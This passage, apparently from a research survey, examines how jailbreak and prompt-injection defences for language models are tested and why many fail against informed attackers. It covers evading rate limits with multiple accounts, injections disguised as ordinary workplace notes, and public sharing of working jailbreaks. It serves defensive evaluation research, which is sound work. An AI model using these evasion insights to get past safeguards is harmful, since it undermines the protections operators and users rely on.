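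When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth on Qwen, at least one of 11 attacks succeeded on 81% of requests. If the attacks had been independent, with the same average success rate, that figure would have been about 95%. Retries can do better than independence predicts if the attacker learns from each refusal.

A rate limit reduces *n*, the number of attempts. With five attempts per account and a 95% chance of stopping each one, the attacker has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once. But ten accounts provide 50 attempts and bring the chance back to 92%, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to get. If the limit is five attempts a day, an attacker with one account can still make 50 attempts in ten days.

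Xu, Evans and Qi suggest using failed attempts to identify and exclude attackers. Their detectors flagged 20–25% of failed attacks. If a system flags one failed attempt in five and closes the account at the first flag, an attacker who succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 21% chance of getting through before the account closes, however many attempts are allowed.

False alarms also accumulate for honest users. At a 5% false-alarm rate, someone who asks 50 ordinary questions has a 92% chance of triggering at least one, and JailGuard's rate was higher. An operator would therefore have to wait for several flags before closing an account, which also gives attackers more attempts.

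### Tests of language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. None withstood attackers who knew about them, although most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. One of the 12 was PIGuard, the prompt-injection detector with the strong results in *BELLS-O*.

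None of the 12 defences takes a vote over rewordings, so these results are indirect evidence about voting. The closest is MELON, which runs a model twice on the same material, once with the user's request and once with a neutral one, and flags the material if both runs take the same action. Agreement is a warning sign here because an action that does not depend on the user's request probably came from a hidden instruction.

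Nasr and colleagues also explain that a stricter detector may not solve the problem, because many successful injections look like ordinary notes or workplace rules. Such a detector could catch them only by flagging many more harmless texts.

The 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues is the main independent evidence on defences that take a vote across answers to reworded prompts. It found no overall benefit, even though its attackers did not tailor their prompts to any defence.

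### What a fair test should report

A fair test assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) takes this rule from cryptography, where the method is public and only a key is secret. The paper accepts a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Rewordings written afresh for each question may meet this standard, but a fixed list of five may not. Even then, an attacker who can use the same rewording model can see what kind of rewordings it tends to write.

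Random testing can't replace testing with informed attacks, because an attacker can search deliberately for failures that random tests may miss. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The report should also show that the attack was a serious attempt to break the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that larger alterations do more damage and that the informed attack does better than generic ones. They also recommend counting an input as safe only if every attack on it fails. If one attack succeeds on half the inputs and another succeeds on the other half, accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but zero against an attacker who can use both.

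Researchers should report accuracy on clean inputs alongside accuracy under attack, because a defence that makes ordinary answers worse may do more harm than it prevents. For a defence that rejects inputs, they should also report how many attacks it catches and how many honest inputs it flags at a range of thresholds.

Finally, the attacker should get as many attempts against the defended model as against the undefended one. A vote over ten rewordings uses ten model calls per attempt, so a test that allows 1,000 calls gives the attacker 1,000 attempts without the defence but only 100 with it. Part of the apparent protection would then come from the attacker having fewer attempts.

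Nasr and colleagues add that automated attacks and automated judges are not enough to test a defence, because people still find failures that automated attacks miss, and the models that judge replies can be fooled.

### Does it help to make attacks more expensive?

Defenders reply that a defence can be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. Xu, Evans and Qi report that the informed attack on their digit detector took about 20 seconds per image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary one. Nasr and colleagues do not count a defence as secure if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors. But they accept that detectors are easy to add and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

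Making an attack take more effort helps more when the attacker has to repeat that effort often. Someone who wants to alter thousands of photographs may have to repeat the search for each one. But once someone finds a jailbreak that works for many users and posts it on a public website, anyone can copy it without searching again.
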